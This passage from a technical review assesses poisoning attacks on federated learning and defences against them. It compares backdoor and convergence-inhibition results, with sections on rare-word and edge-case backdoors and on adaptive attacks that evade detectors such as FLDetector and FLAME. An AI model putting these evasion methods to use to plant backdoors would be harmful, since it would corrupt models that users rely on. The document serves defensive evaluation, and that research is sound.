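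The data-poisoning losses probably overstate the danger. Each compromised FEMNIST client trained on 20,000 mislabelled examples, about 1,000 times as many as an average honest client held. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 100 times the average to be the practical limit, and at that size they found negligible losses even with 10% of clients compromised. Capping the amount of data per client is therefore a simple defence. The client's own software can enforce the cap, since a data poisoner hasn't tampered with it.

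The model-poisoning losses depend heavily on how many clients are sampled per round, because a single enormous update ends all learning under plain averaging. With 50 clients per round, the model had about 200 rounds on average to learn before that happened, but deployed federations may sample up to 5,000. If the same share of clients were compromised, about 39% of rounds with 5,000 clients would include a compromised one, and the first such round would almost certainly occur within ten rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that larger rounds help this attack. Their explanation that sampling protects plain averaging therefore holds only when rounds are small.

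Very large updates are also the easiest to stop. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack with a realistic share of compromised clients lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point on any of the three datasets. Clipping needs less computation because it checks each update once, while Multi-Krum compares every pair, or about 12.5 million pairs in a round of 5,000 updates.

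A longer test ran for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending malicious updates. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost no accuracy, and clipping lost less than 5 points. These results support using a defence that takes little compute much more strongly than using none, although a federation that trains continuously might lose some accuracy under clipping.

### The Stack Overflow test

The Stack Overflow test by Khan and colleagues also used plain averaging, but with a larger federation of 342,477 clients, each a user of the site. The server sampled 50 clients per round for 1,500 rounds. Khan and colleagues round the number of clients to 300,000, so an attacker would have to take over 60,000 devices to control the usual 20% share, which they consider impractical.

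The Fang attack did no damage when only a small share of devices was compromised, but the paper gives two thresholds for this. It reports in the same paragraph that plain averaging was unaffected below 5% and that attack impact was zero below 2%. Both can be true if the effect between 2% and 5% was too small to matter. The safer figure to quote for zero effect is 2%, or 6,000 devices.

The malicious updates were probably of moderate size, and the honest ones outweighed them. Sampling doesn't explain this result, because with 2% of clients compromised, about 64% of rounds would include at least one malicious update. An attacker who knew that the server used a plain average could send a far larger update, so the 2% threshold for this attack doesn't apply to every attack on such a federation.

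### Small federations and worst cases

In a cross-silo federation, client sampling offers no protection, and one compromised member may make up a tenth of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues still consider model poisoning impractical there, because contracts bind the members, professionals maintain their software, and an attacker would need access to a member's systems throughout training, not just long enough to copy a database.

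They therefore tested only data poisoning by the members' own customers or patients. With 50 members, these attacks had almost no effect even under plain averaging, whether the malicious customers were spread across all members or concentrated in a few.

The argument from contracts and security is only about how likely a break-in is. Attack studies with a fifth of the clients compromised are still relevant to how much damage a break-in would do, since in a federation of ten hospitals, that is two hospitals.

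Testing with a large share of compromised clients is also a cautious way to evaluate a defence, because a defence that withstands 20% will usually withstand 0.01% as well. When testing an attack, though, a large share makes the attack look more effective than it would be with a smaller one.

Recent attack papers still use high shares of compromised clients. *XFED* (2026), which proposes an attack by clients that don't cooperate with one another, simulates 10,000 clients with 1% sampled per round. That resembles a deployed federation, but the compromised share ranges from 1% to 30%, whereas a share of 0.01% would be a single client. Under SignGuard, a robust aggregation rule, attack impact was 22.5 points with 5% of clients compromised and 73.2 points with 20%.

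### Which inputs honest clients also hold

The results above concern convergence inhibition. A parallel dispute over backdoors began with *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019). In earlier image tests by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, no honest client held an image with the trigger feature. Sun and colleagues dropped that condition. They trained a digit classifier on handwriting from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round, and the attacker tried to make it classify sevens written by 30 chosen people as ones. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same sevens.

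One attacker appeared in every round, equivalent to compromising 3.3% of clients, and another in every tenth round, equivalent to 0.33%. The backdoor became less effective as the share of compromised clients fell below 1%. It was also harder to plant when it targeted more writers, because the model had to learn more exceptions and honest clients held more examples that contradicted them.

Clipping updates to a length of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of main-task accuracy. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so this limit left nearly all of them unchanged. A limit of 5 was too loose on its own, but adding a little random noise made it more effective. Sun and colleagues concluded that an attack needs many attackers to be reasonably successful, though they warned that better attacks might exist within the same limits.

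Wang and colleagues replied in *Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning*. One of their edge-case tests used sevens from Swedish church records. The experiment was nearly the same, with 3,383 clients and 30 per round, except that honest clients' data had no sevens in that style. This was one of the backdoors that required control of only 0.5–1% of clients and could get past clipping. An attacker who took part in one round in a hundred could still plant the backdoor gradually if training went on long enough.

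The two sets of results are compatible. Honest clients repair a backdoor when they hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted inputs, and Wang and colleagues' backdoors also weakened in that case. Targeting inputs that are rare in training also limits the attacker. In most cross-device federations the clients are also the model's users, so those inputs will be rare in use too, unless the attacker supplies them.

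### Backdoors with 0.1% and 0.5% of clients

Yoo and Kwak report that compromising 0.1% of clients was enough for their rare-word backdoor to succeed more than 90% of the time on a two-label sentiment task. A 20-topic news task needed about 0.3%. The simulation had only 100 clients, so it represented 0.1% by having one compromised client take part in every hundredth round, or about twice in a run of 200 rounds.

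This substitution can make an ordinary backdoor look stronger than it would be in a large federation. Suppose the attacker's update would move a parameter by 1 if the server didn't average it with others. With ten clients per round, the parameter jumps by 0.1 once every hundred rounds. With 1,000 clients per round and the same compromised share, it moves by about 0.001 every round.

If honest training removes a tenth of the displacement per round, the small federation peaks at 0.1, while the large one never gets above 0.01. If it removes almost nothing, both reach about 0.1 after a hundred rounds. Honest training removes little of the displacement in rare-word embeddings, so Yoo and Kwak's result may carry over to large federations better than most results do.

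Yoo and Kwak's attack also suggests that defences with little effect on speed or accuracy may not be enough, because norm clipping barely reduced the attack's final success. The median and Multi-Krum stopped it when the share of compromised clients was low. But the median made aggregation take four to five times as long, even when the server applied it only to the word embeddings, and Multi-Krum reduced ordinary accuracy by about 7 points. Yoo and Kwak caution that the compromised share could be far smaller in federations with more than 10,000 clients.

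Lai and colleagues simulated more clients, with 5,600 in a sentiment task and 3,400 in a handwriting task. With 0.5% of clients compromised, their attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on 15% of the honest clients. With 0.1% compromised, its success rate still averaged about 75% on the most affected quarter of clients. In the handwriting task, clipping or noise cut this rate to 4.6% but also lowered ordinary accuracy by about 24 percentage points. Because the researchers ranked clients by their results, all these figures overstate the risk to a typical client.

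Lai and colleagues cite Shejwalkar and colleagues in calling such shares practical. But the attack Lai and colleagues test alters the submitted updates, so the relevant limit is 0.01%. A share of 0.5% is fifty times that limit and would be 5 million phones in a federation the size of Gboard's.

They also offer a theoretical reason why few attackers might be enough. When clients' data differ, honest updates point in many directions and partly cancel out, while the compromised clients all pull towards the same backdoored model. Suppose m of n clients are compromised, all updates have the same length before the attackers scale theirs by an average of 0.95, and each honest update lies at an angle β from the direction exactly opposite to the attack. The attackers then prevail in a round if

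0.95 · m ≥ (n − m) · cos β.

Lai and colleagues replace cos β with 1 − β²/2, which is accurate only for small angles. At 80°, their formula requires 2.6% of clients, whereas the exact cosine requires about 15%. A share of 0.5% is enough only when β is about 89.7°, where honest updates offer almost no resistance. Very uneven data might produce such angles, but the published formula makes the condition look easier to meet than it is.

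### Evidence from 2026

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, retested published convergence-inhibition and backdoor attacks on image, text and tabular data. They tried to reproduce practical conditions, including differences in clients' computing power and connections. They found that idealised tests often overstate the risk. Under practical conditions, results varied more between datasets and were less stable. Several attacks that had seemed consistently strong lost their effect or clearly damaged main-task accuracy.

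Most attack studies ignore that a server may leave out clients that take too long. An attacker who needs the honest clients' updates has to wait for the slowest of them before computing a malicious one, and may then report too late. Attacks that need a lot of extra computation may also miss the cutoff.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect of sampling with a federation of 100 clients, ten of them chosen per round. To have a 99% chance of at least four compromised clients in a round, the attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100. They also calculate that an attack lasting five rounds in a row has only a 0.001% chance, but this is the chance that one particular client is chosen in all five. If ten of the 100 clients are compromised, at least one takes part in 67% of rounds, and the chance that at least one takes part in each of five given consecutive rounds is about 13%.

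Of the 14 federated learning platforms in their survey, 11 list no defence against poisoning, including six of the eight that support real deployments as well as simulation. Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that deployed applications used only plain averaging. If so, many operators lack the low-overhead defence on which the case for safety largely rests.

The gap between laboratory and deployed systems may be smaller than it looks, since 12 of the 14 platforms offer differential privacy, a technique for hiding any one person's contribution. In federated learning, this often means clipping each client's update and adding noise, the same steps that Sun and colleagues used against backdoors. But a platform's feature list doesn't show whether operators switch differential privacy on. Chen and colleagues' attack tests are also simulations, so they provide evidence about realistic conditions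 but not about attacks on live federations.

### Which goal is the greater threat

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider convergence inhibition especially relevant to deployed systems because it affects every user and can go unnoticed for a long time. A company might use it to make a competitor's product slightly worse. Khan and colleagues call backdoors "much weaker" because they affect only some inputs.

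Sun and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that a general loss of accuracy is easier to detect than a backdoor because a defender usually doesn't know which inputs the backdoor targets. Peter Kairouz co-wrote both this paper and the one by Shejwalkar and colleagues. Wang and colleagues concede that their backdoors would affect few users, but point out that the harm could fall disproportionately on small groups, such as people with unusual handwriting or members of an ethnic minority.

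The disagreement over detection is partly about how much accuracy is lost. An operator who tracks accuracy would notice a sudden drop of 10 points but might never notice that a model is 2 points worse than it could have been. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor no matter how often it succeeds.

Counting errors favours the first view. If a service makes a billion predictions a day, a one-point loss of accuracy adds 10 million errors. A backdoor that targets one input in a million and works 90% of the time adds 900. But the attacker chooses those errors, and they may matter far more than millions of poor word suggestions.

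In large federations that clip updates, backdoors seem more feasible than convergence inhibition. With a realistic share of malicious clients, convergence inhibition lowered accuracy in such federations by at most about one percentage point in tests of up to 1,000 rounds, while backdoors built on rare words or unusual inputs could get past clipping. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, although it barely affects overall accuracy even without a defence.

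Backdoors are a more credible threat than convergence inhibition to a large federation that clips client updates, though most of the evidence comes from cases where the attacker controls at least 0.5% of clients. Without clipping, convergence inhibition is the more urgent problem, because a single very large update can stop the model from learning.

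## What defence evaluations establish

Researchers usually support a defence with an experiment in which an attack did little damage while the defence was running. Inferring that the defence would protect a real federation takes five more premises:

- The attack was about as strong as a capable attacker could make it.
- The attack would have succeeded on the same task without the defence.
- The code for the attack and the defence was correct.
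- The server used only information that it would have in practice.
- The researchers tested both convergence inhibition and backdoors, since a defence against one may do little against the other.

### Six pitfalls in 50 papers

Khan and colleagues surveyed how 50 papers on defences had run their tests, and identified six common pitfalls.

| Pitfall | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Datasets on which attacks do little harm | About 30% of papers used only MNIST |
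| Similar data on every client | About 50% used IID data |
| Slow training algorithms | About 40% used FedSGD |
| Small federations | Only 24% included a cross-device test |
| Weak attacks | About 40% relied on simple attacks such as random noise or flipped labels |
| Overall accuracy only | Only 4% reported results for individual clients |

The 30% figure for MNIST is probably too high. In the paper's list of the 50 evaluations, only six (12%) used MNIST alone, and about 35 used it at all. The 30% is closer to MNIST's share of all the datasets in the list.

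Four of the six pitfalls can hide a defence's weaknesses. The other two don't necessarily make a defence look better than it is, because FedSGD tends to make convergence-inhibition attacks look stronger and tests on small federations usually assume a large share of compromised clients.

The survey has no figures for coding errors or unrealistic server knowledge. It lists the attacks in each paper, and fewer than ten of the 50 papers tested a backdoor together with any other kind of attack. Most of these defences therefore have evidence for only one of the two attack goals, inhibiting convergence or planting a backdoor.

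Counting pitfalls shows how many conclusions have weak support, but not how many are wrong. Khan and colleagues retested the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover to find out whether the pitfalls matter.

### Retests of FLDetector and FedRecover

In the retests by Khan and colleagues, FLDetector made no mistakes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On FEMNIST it flagged no one, so it missed every attacker and raised no false alarms. FLDetector's original evaluation also used FEMNIST, according to the survey. Khan and colleagues made small changes to the images or labels and do not report a run without them, so the failure could come from those changes or from another difference in the set-up.

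FedRecover repairs a model after the server has identified the attackers. The server stores every client's updates during the original training, then trains again without the attackers. To reduce the honest clients' work, it estimates most of their new updates from the stored ones. The clients compute exact updates only in the first and last rounds, at intervals in between, and when an estimate looks abnormal.

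On MNIST, an attack lowered accuracy from 92% to 80%, and FedRecover brought it back to 91%. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the repaired models were still 11 and 19 percentage points below their original accuracy.

In one comparison, the simpler method of training a new model from scratch, without the attackers, was more accurate than FedRecover for the same number of exact updates. Retraining for 40 rounds reached about 80% accuracy, while FedRecover, with exact updates in a fifth of its rounds, reached about 76%. Retraining also avoided storing old updates, which took up about 200 gigabytes for one MNIST run.

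FedRecover also depends on correct detection. On FEMNIST, the attack left accuracy at 66%. When the server misclassified 30% of the attackers and 30% of the honest clients, recovery raised accuracy to only 67%, or to 70% with more exact updates at the start. A test that assumes perfect detection would not reveal this problem.

### What an adaptive attack adds

A defence that stops a fixed attack may fail once attackers learn how it works. Researchers test for this with adaptive attacks. Khan and colleagues designed one against FLDetector and tested it with 20% of clients compromised.

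| Dataset and algorithm | Attackers missed | Honest clients removed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FedSGD | 100% | 45% |
| MNIST, FedAvg | 100% | 1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, FedSGD | 30% | 62% |
| Fashion-MNIST, FedAvg | 100% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, FedSGD | 33% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10, FedAvg | 67% | 17% |

Both error rates were zero on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST against the non-adaptive attack. The adaptive results on FEMNIST add little, because FLDetector had already missed every attacker there without adaptation. FLDetector caught every attacker in only two of the 32 combinations of dataset, algorithm and attacker share, and in those two it also removed 21% and 37% of the honest clients.

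Neither FedAvg nor FedSGD is the harder test for every defence. FedAvg made the trimmed mean more robust, but FLDetector missed at least as many attackers with FedAvg as with FedSGD in every row.

These results measure whether the adaptive attack evades detection. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of models trained under that attack, so the results don't show how much the attack harms them. An attacker who has to avoid detection may do less damage.

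Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, tested seven defences against a new backdoor attack, with four of 20 clients compromised. On Tiny-ImageNet, the older attacks DBA and Neurotoxin failed against Bulyan, the robust learning rate and DeepSight, which clusters clients by how their models behave. The new attack defeated all three, although Bulyan largely stopped the default version until Fang and Chen adapted the attack to it.

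Some attacks adapt to the model rather than to the defence, and they can also change whether a defence appears to work. Bouchiha and colleagues tested 13 defences for federated learning without a central server, using CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. They counted a test as a failure if the backdoor worked on at least half of the triggered inputs for at least one honest client. The defences failed in 21% of tests against Neurotoxin, 35% against A3FL and 75% against IBA. Some of IBA's triggers may also fool a clean model, so the 75% may overstate how often the defences let a backdoor through.

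A successful adaptive attack shows that the defence is vulnerable. If the attack fails, the strength of the evidence for the defence depends on how hard the researchers tried to break it, because a better attack might have succeeded.

### Errors in the code

Dao and colleagues found that the code for most backdoor attacks adds the trigger to an image after normalising it. An attacker would have to add the trigger to the original image, before any processing.

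Suppose the software normalises an image by subtracting 0.5 from each pixel and dividing by 0.25. Pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white) then become −2 to 2. If the code adds a "white" square afterwards by setting pixels to 1, the model receives the equivalent of 0.75, a light grey. If the code sets them to 3, the model receives the equivalent of 1.25, which is brighter than white and can't occur in a real image. Adding a trigger after normalisation without using the new scale can therefore make it weaker or stronger than it should be.

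The official code for A3FL limits altered images to values from −2 to 2. Dao and colleagues say the correct range is 0 to 1 and that the attack became much less effective after they changed it, though they give no figures. Whether the original range was an error depends on the type of normalisation. With the type in the example, −2 to 2 is correct, and the change would have weakened the attack unfairly.

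They also found that the code for 3DFed, another backdoor attack, miscalculated the distances that DeepSight uses to group clients. This error badly impaired DeepSight's ability to detect malicious updates, so the attack's success against DeepSight in that code is weak evidence against the defence itself.

The A3FL and 3DFed errors made attacks look too strong, but an error that weakens an attack would make a defence look too good. Researchers can catch many such errors by first reproducing the published results for the attack and the defence separately. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that their own code, including its version of FLAME, may contain mistakes.

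### Precision, recall and the conflict over FLAME

FLAME is a defence that groups updates by direction and discards the outliers. It was one of the best defences against backdoors in the FLPoison benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, where attacks on CIFAR-10 had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 17.9% under FLAME and 57.9% under plain averaging. In the BackFed benchmark by Dao and colleagues, however, a fixed-pattern backdoor on the same dataset had a higher ASR under FLAME (84.2%) than under plain averaging (58.2%).

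Dao and colleagues also measured how well each defence identified malicious updates. Recall is the share of malicious updates that the server removed, and precision is the share of removed updates that were malicious. Both cover only rounds with at least one malicious update, while the false-alarm rate covers only rounds without any. The table gives results for the fixed pattern on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Precision | Recall | False alarms | ASR |
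|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | – | – | – | 58.2% |
| FLAME | 4.1% | 11.5% | 39.3% | 84.2% |
| DeepSight | 6.7% | 10.4% | 25.6% | 68.2% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 10.7% | 66.6% | 99.1% | 81.6% |
| FLDetector | 40.0% | 20.0% | 5% | 51.9% |
| Multi-Krum, given the number of malicious updates | 83.0% | 83.0% | 0% | 12.2% |

FLAME was less precise than removing updates at random would have been. In rounds with at least one malicious update, about 15% of updates were malicious on average, so random removal would have had a precision of about 15%. FLAME's figures imply that it removed about four of the ten updates per round, nearly all of them honest. That would have raised the malicious share of the remaining updates from 15% to about 23%, which could explain why the backdoor worked better than with no defence.

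The paper says FLAME partially mitigates attacks, but its table doesn't support this. The attack success rate was higher under FLAME than under plain averaging for four of the five attacks, and 100% under both for the fifth, IBA.

The text also says optimised triggers defeat every detector, yet the table shows BackdoorIndicator held A3FL to 17.2%. This defence adds a test task to the model and checks how each client's update affects that task. It flagged 99.1% of updates in rounds without an attacker and reduced accuracy to 61.3%, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging. It may have limited A3FL mainly by rejecting almost every update.

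Neither FLDetector's precision nor its recall varied across the five attacks. This would happen if the server removed the same five clients each time, including two of the ten attackers. FLDetector was therefore probably not responding to the attacks.

Comparing the two benchmarks helps explain the conflict over FLAME. Both trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a nominal α of 0.5 for non-IID data and poisoned about 20 of every 64 examples, but they differed in other ways.

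| | FLPoison | BackFed |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in each round | All 20 or all 50 | 10 of 100, chosen at random |
| Compromised clients | 4 of 20 or 24 of 50 | 10 of 100 |
| Training before the attack | None listed | 2,300 rounds |
| Reported ASR | Average over seven attacks | Separate for each attack |

Averaging across attacks could hide a failure. FLAME's average ASR of 17.9% is consistent with an ASR of 84% against one of the seven attacks and about 7% against each of the others. Two of the seven rarely worked on CIFAR-10 under any defence, which lowers the average further.

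Uneven data is a less likely explanation, because FLAME's average ASR in FLPoison's FedOpt runs on CIFAR-10 was similar on non-IID data (20.3%) and IID data (21.4%).

The number of clients per round may matter, since FLAME needs enough updates to form reliable groups. When Dao and colleagues sampled 30 clients per round on FEMNIST, FLAME's recall against the fixed pattern rose to 69.4%. But about 10% of the updates were malicious, so its precision of 13.5% was still only slightly better than chance.

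Bouchiha and colleagues found that with a central server and every client taking part, FLAME limited Neurotoxin to an ASR of roughly 16–21% on phone-sensor data, in line with FLPoison's results. In their decentralised tests, each client combined updates from only ten neighbours, but FLAME still limited Neurotoxin to 23.9% on non-IID CIFAR-10. Small groups of updates are therefore not enough on their own to make FLAME fail.

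BackFed's long training before the attack is another possible cause. Honest updates from a well-trained model largely cancel out, so they may have no common direction for FLAME to detect. A coding error is also possible, and Dao and colleagues note that FLAME's grouping is sensitive to its settings. Running both versions of the code in both set-ups would help separate these explanations. For now, the evidence for FLAME is strongest when every client takes part in every round, and an operator who samples a few clients per round shouldn't rely on FLAME.

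### What the server has to know

Multi-Krum's results in the table depend on information that a real server wouldn't have. Dao and colleagues gave it the exact number of malicious updates in each round, and it removed that many. Its precision and recall were therefore equal, and it had no false alarms because it removed nothing when the number was zero. That number varies unpredictably when the server samples clients at random.

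Even with this help, Multi-Krum left an ASR of 60.5% for A3FL and 35.4% for the edge-case attack, although the paper's text gives the edge-case figure as below 20%. On FEMNIST, Multi-Krum removed only 2.1% of malicious updates in the edge-case attack and 0.2% in IBA, while random removal would have caught about 10%.

In FLPoison, the number of compromised clients is the same in every round, so a server could more plausibly use a fixed estimate of it. Multi-Krum had the lowest average attack success rate (ASR) of any defence in FLPoison's CIFAR-10 tests, at 8.6%.

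Fang and Chen tested what happens when the server's estimate of the number of attackers is wrong. They configured Bulyan for up to four attackers among 20 clients, the most it can tolerate, and varied the real number. These are the success rates of their adapted attack after 100 rounds.

| Actual attackers | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.4% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 61.2% | 92.5% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 100% |
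| 8 | 88.9% | 100% |

Bulyan failed even with four attackers, when the server's assumption was correct. Staying within a rule's stated limit therefore doesn't guarantee protection from backdoors.

Zhang and colleagues gave FLTrust a clean server dataset with the same distribution as the clients' data, and it had the best average accuracy under convergence-inhibition attacks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Dao and colleagues left FLTrust out of their tests because they assumed the server has no clean data. Bouchiha and colleagues excluded methods like FLTrust because their federation has no server.

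FLTrust is a realistic option only if the operator can obtain data for the server. A keyboard company could pay volunteers to type sample messages, but a group of hospitals might be unable to share even a few patient records. FLPoison's results don't show how well FLTrust works when the server's data differ from the clients' combined data.

### Rankings across both goals

The best defence against one kind of attack may be a poor choice against the other. The table gives FLPoison averages from Zhang and colleagues. The DnC defence finds the main direction in which the updates differ and removes the updates furthest along it.

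| Defence | Accuracy under convergence attacks, MNIST | Accuracy under convergence attacks, CIFAR-10 | ASR of targeted attacks, MNIST | ASR of targeted attacks, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
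| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the median raised accuracy under convergence-inhibition attacks by almost 12 points but lowered the attack success rate by only three points. Multi-Krum did best against targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, but it was less accurate than plain averaging under convergence-inhibition attacks on MNIST. Against targeted attacks, FLTrust was much better than DnC on MNIST and much worse on CIFAR-10. FLAME had the most even results of the six defences, though BackFed's results are a reason for caution.

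Defence rankings also depend on the share of clients that are compromised. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 10% to 48% on MNIST, accuracy under convergence-inhibition attacks fell by about 35% with Krum and 20% with FLAME, but by only about 1% with FLTrust and DnC.

Some defences are missing from rankings because they failed to run. FoolsGold has no CIFAR-10 results in FLPoison because its settings caused errors on that dataset. An operator should count such a failure as a weakness, but an average over completed runs excludes it.

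### What certified defences guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a particular prediction. Unlike an experiment, the proof covers attacks within that limit that nobody has invented yet. It doesn't guarantee that the prediction is correct.

CRFL guarantees predictions only against triggers of limited size. During training, the server clips the model's parameters and adds random noise to them. To classify an input, it makes many noisy copies of the model and takes a majority vote of their predictions. The result can't change if the attacker's alterations to the training data are smaller than a certain radius, which depends on the input. More noise gives a larger radius but a less accurate model.

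Fang and Chen measured this trade-off. At a low noise level, their attack succeeded almost every time, which is consistent with the proof because the trigger was larger than the radius. When they added enough noise for the radius to cover the trigger, CRFL stopped the attack in most rounds, but the model lost nearly half of its main-task accuracy compared with plain averaging.

CRFL also did badly in FLPoison. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured an average ASR of 63.4% with CRFL and 57.9% with plain averaging. Average accuracy under the same attacks was 53.9% with CRFL, about ten points lower than with plain averaging.

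Other certified defences give guarantees that hold up to a certain number of compromised clients. The server trains many models, each on a different subset of the clients, and takes a majority vote. If each model uses ten of 100 clients, one compromised client can affect 10% of the models. At worst, it moves ten percentage points of the vote from the winning label to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe if the winner leads by more than 20 points. Five compromised clients can affect about 42% of the models, so the lead has to be more than 83 points.

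Fang and Chen didn't test this method because it can require hundreds of models. Each model also learns from fewer clients, and Fang and Chen note that certified defences generally produce less accurate models.

### What a sound evaluation reports

- Main-task accuracy with and without the defence, both with and without an attack.
- The same attack against plain averaging, to confirm that it works on the task.
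- Results for both convergence inhibition and backdoors, including an adaptive attack on the defence.
- Separate results for each attack, dataset and data split, with the variation between repeated runs.
- For a detector, its precision, recall and false alarms, along with the share of updates that were malicious.
- Everything the server has to know, and what happens when that information is wrong or missing.
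- A comparison with the simplest alternative at the same cost, such as retraining from scratch.
- Public code that reproduces earlier results for both the attack and the defence.
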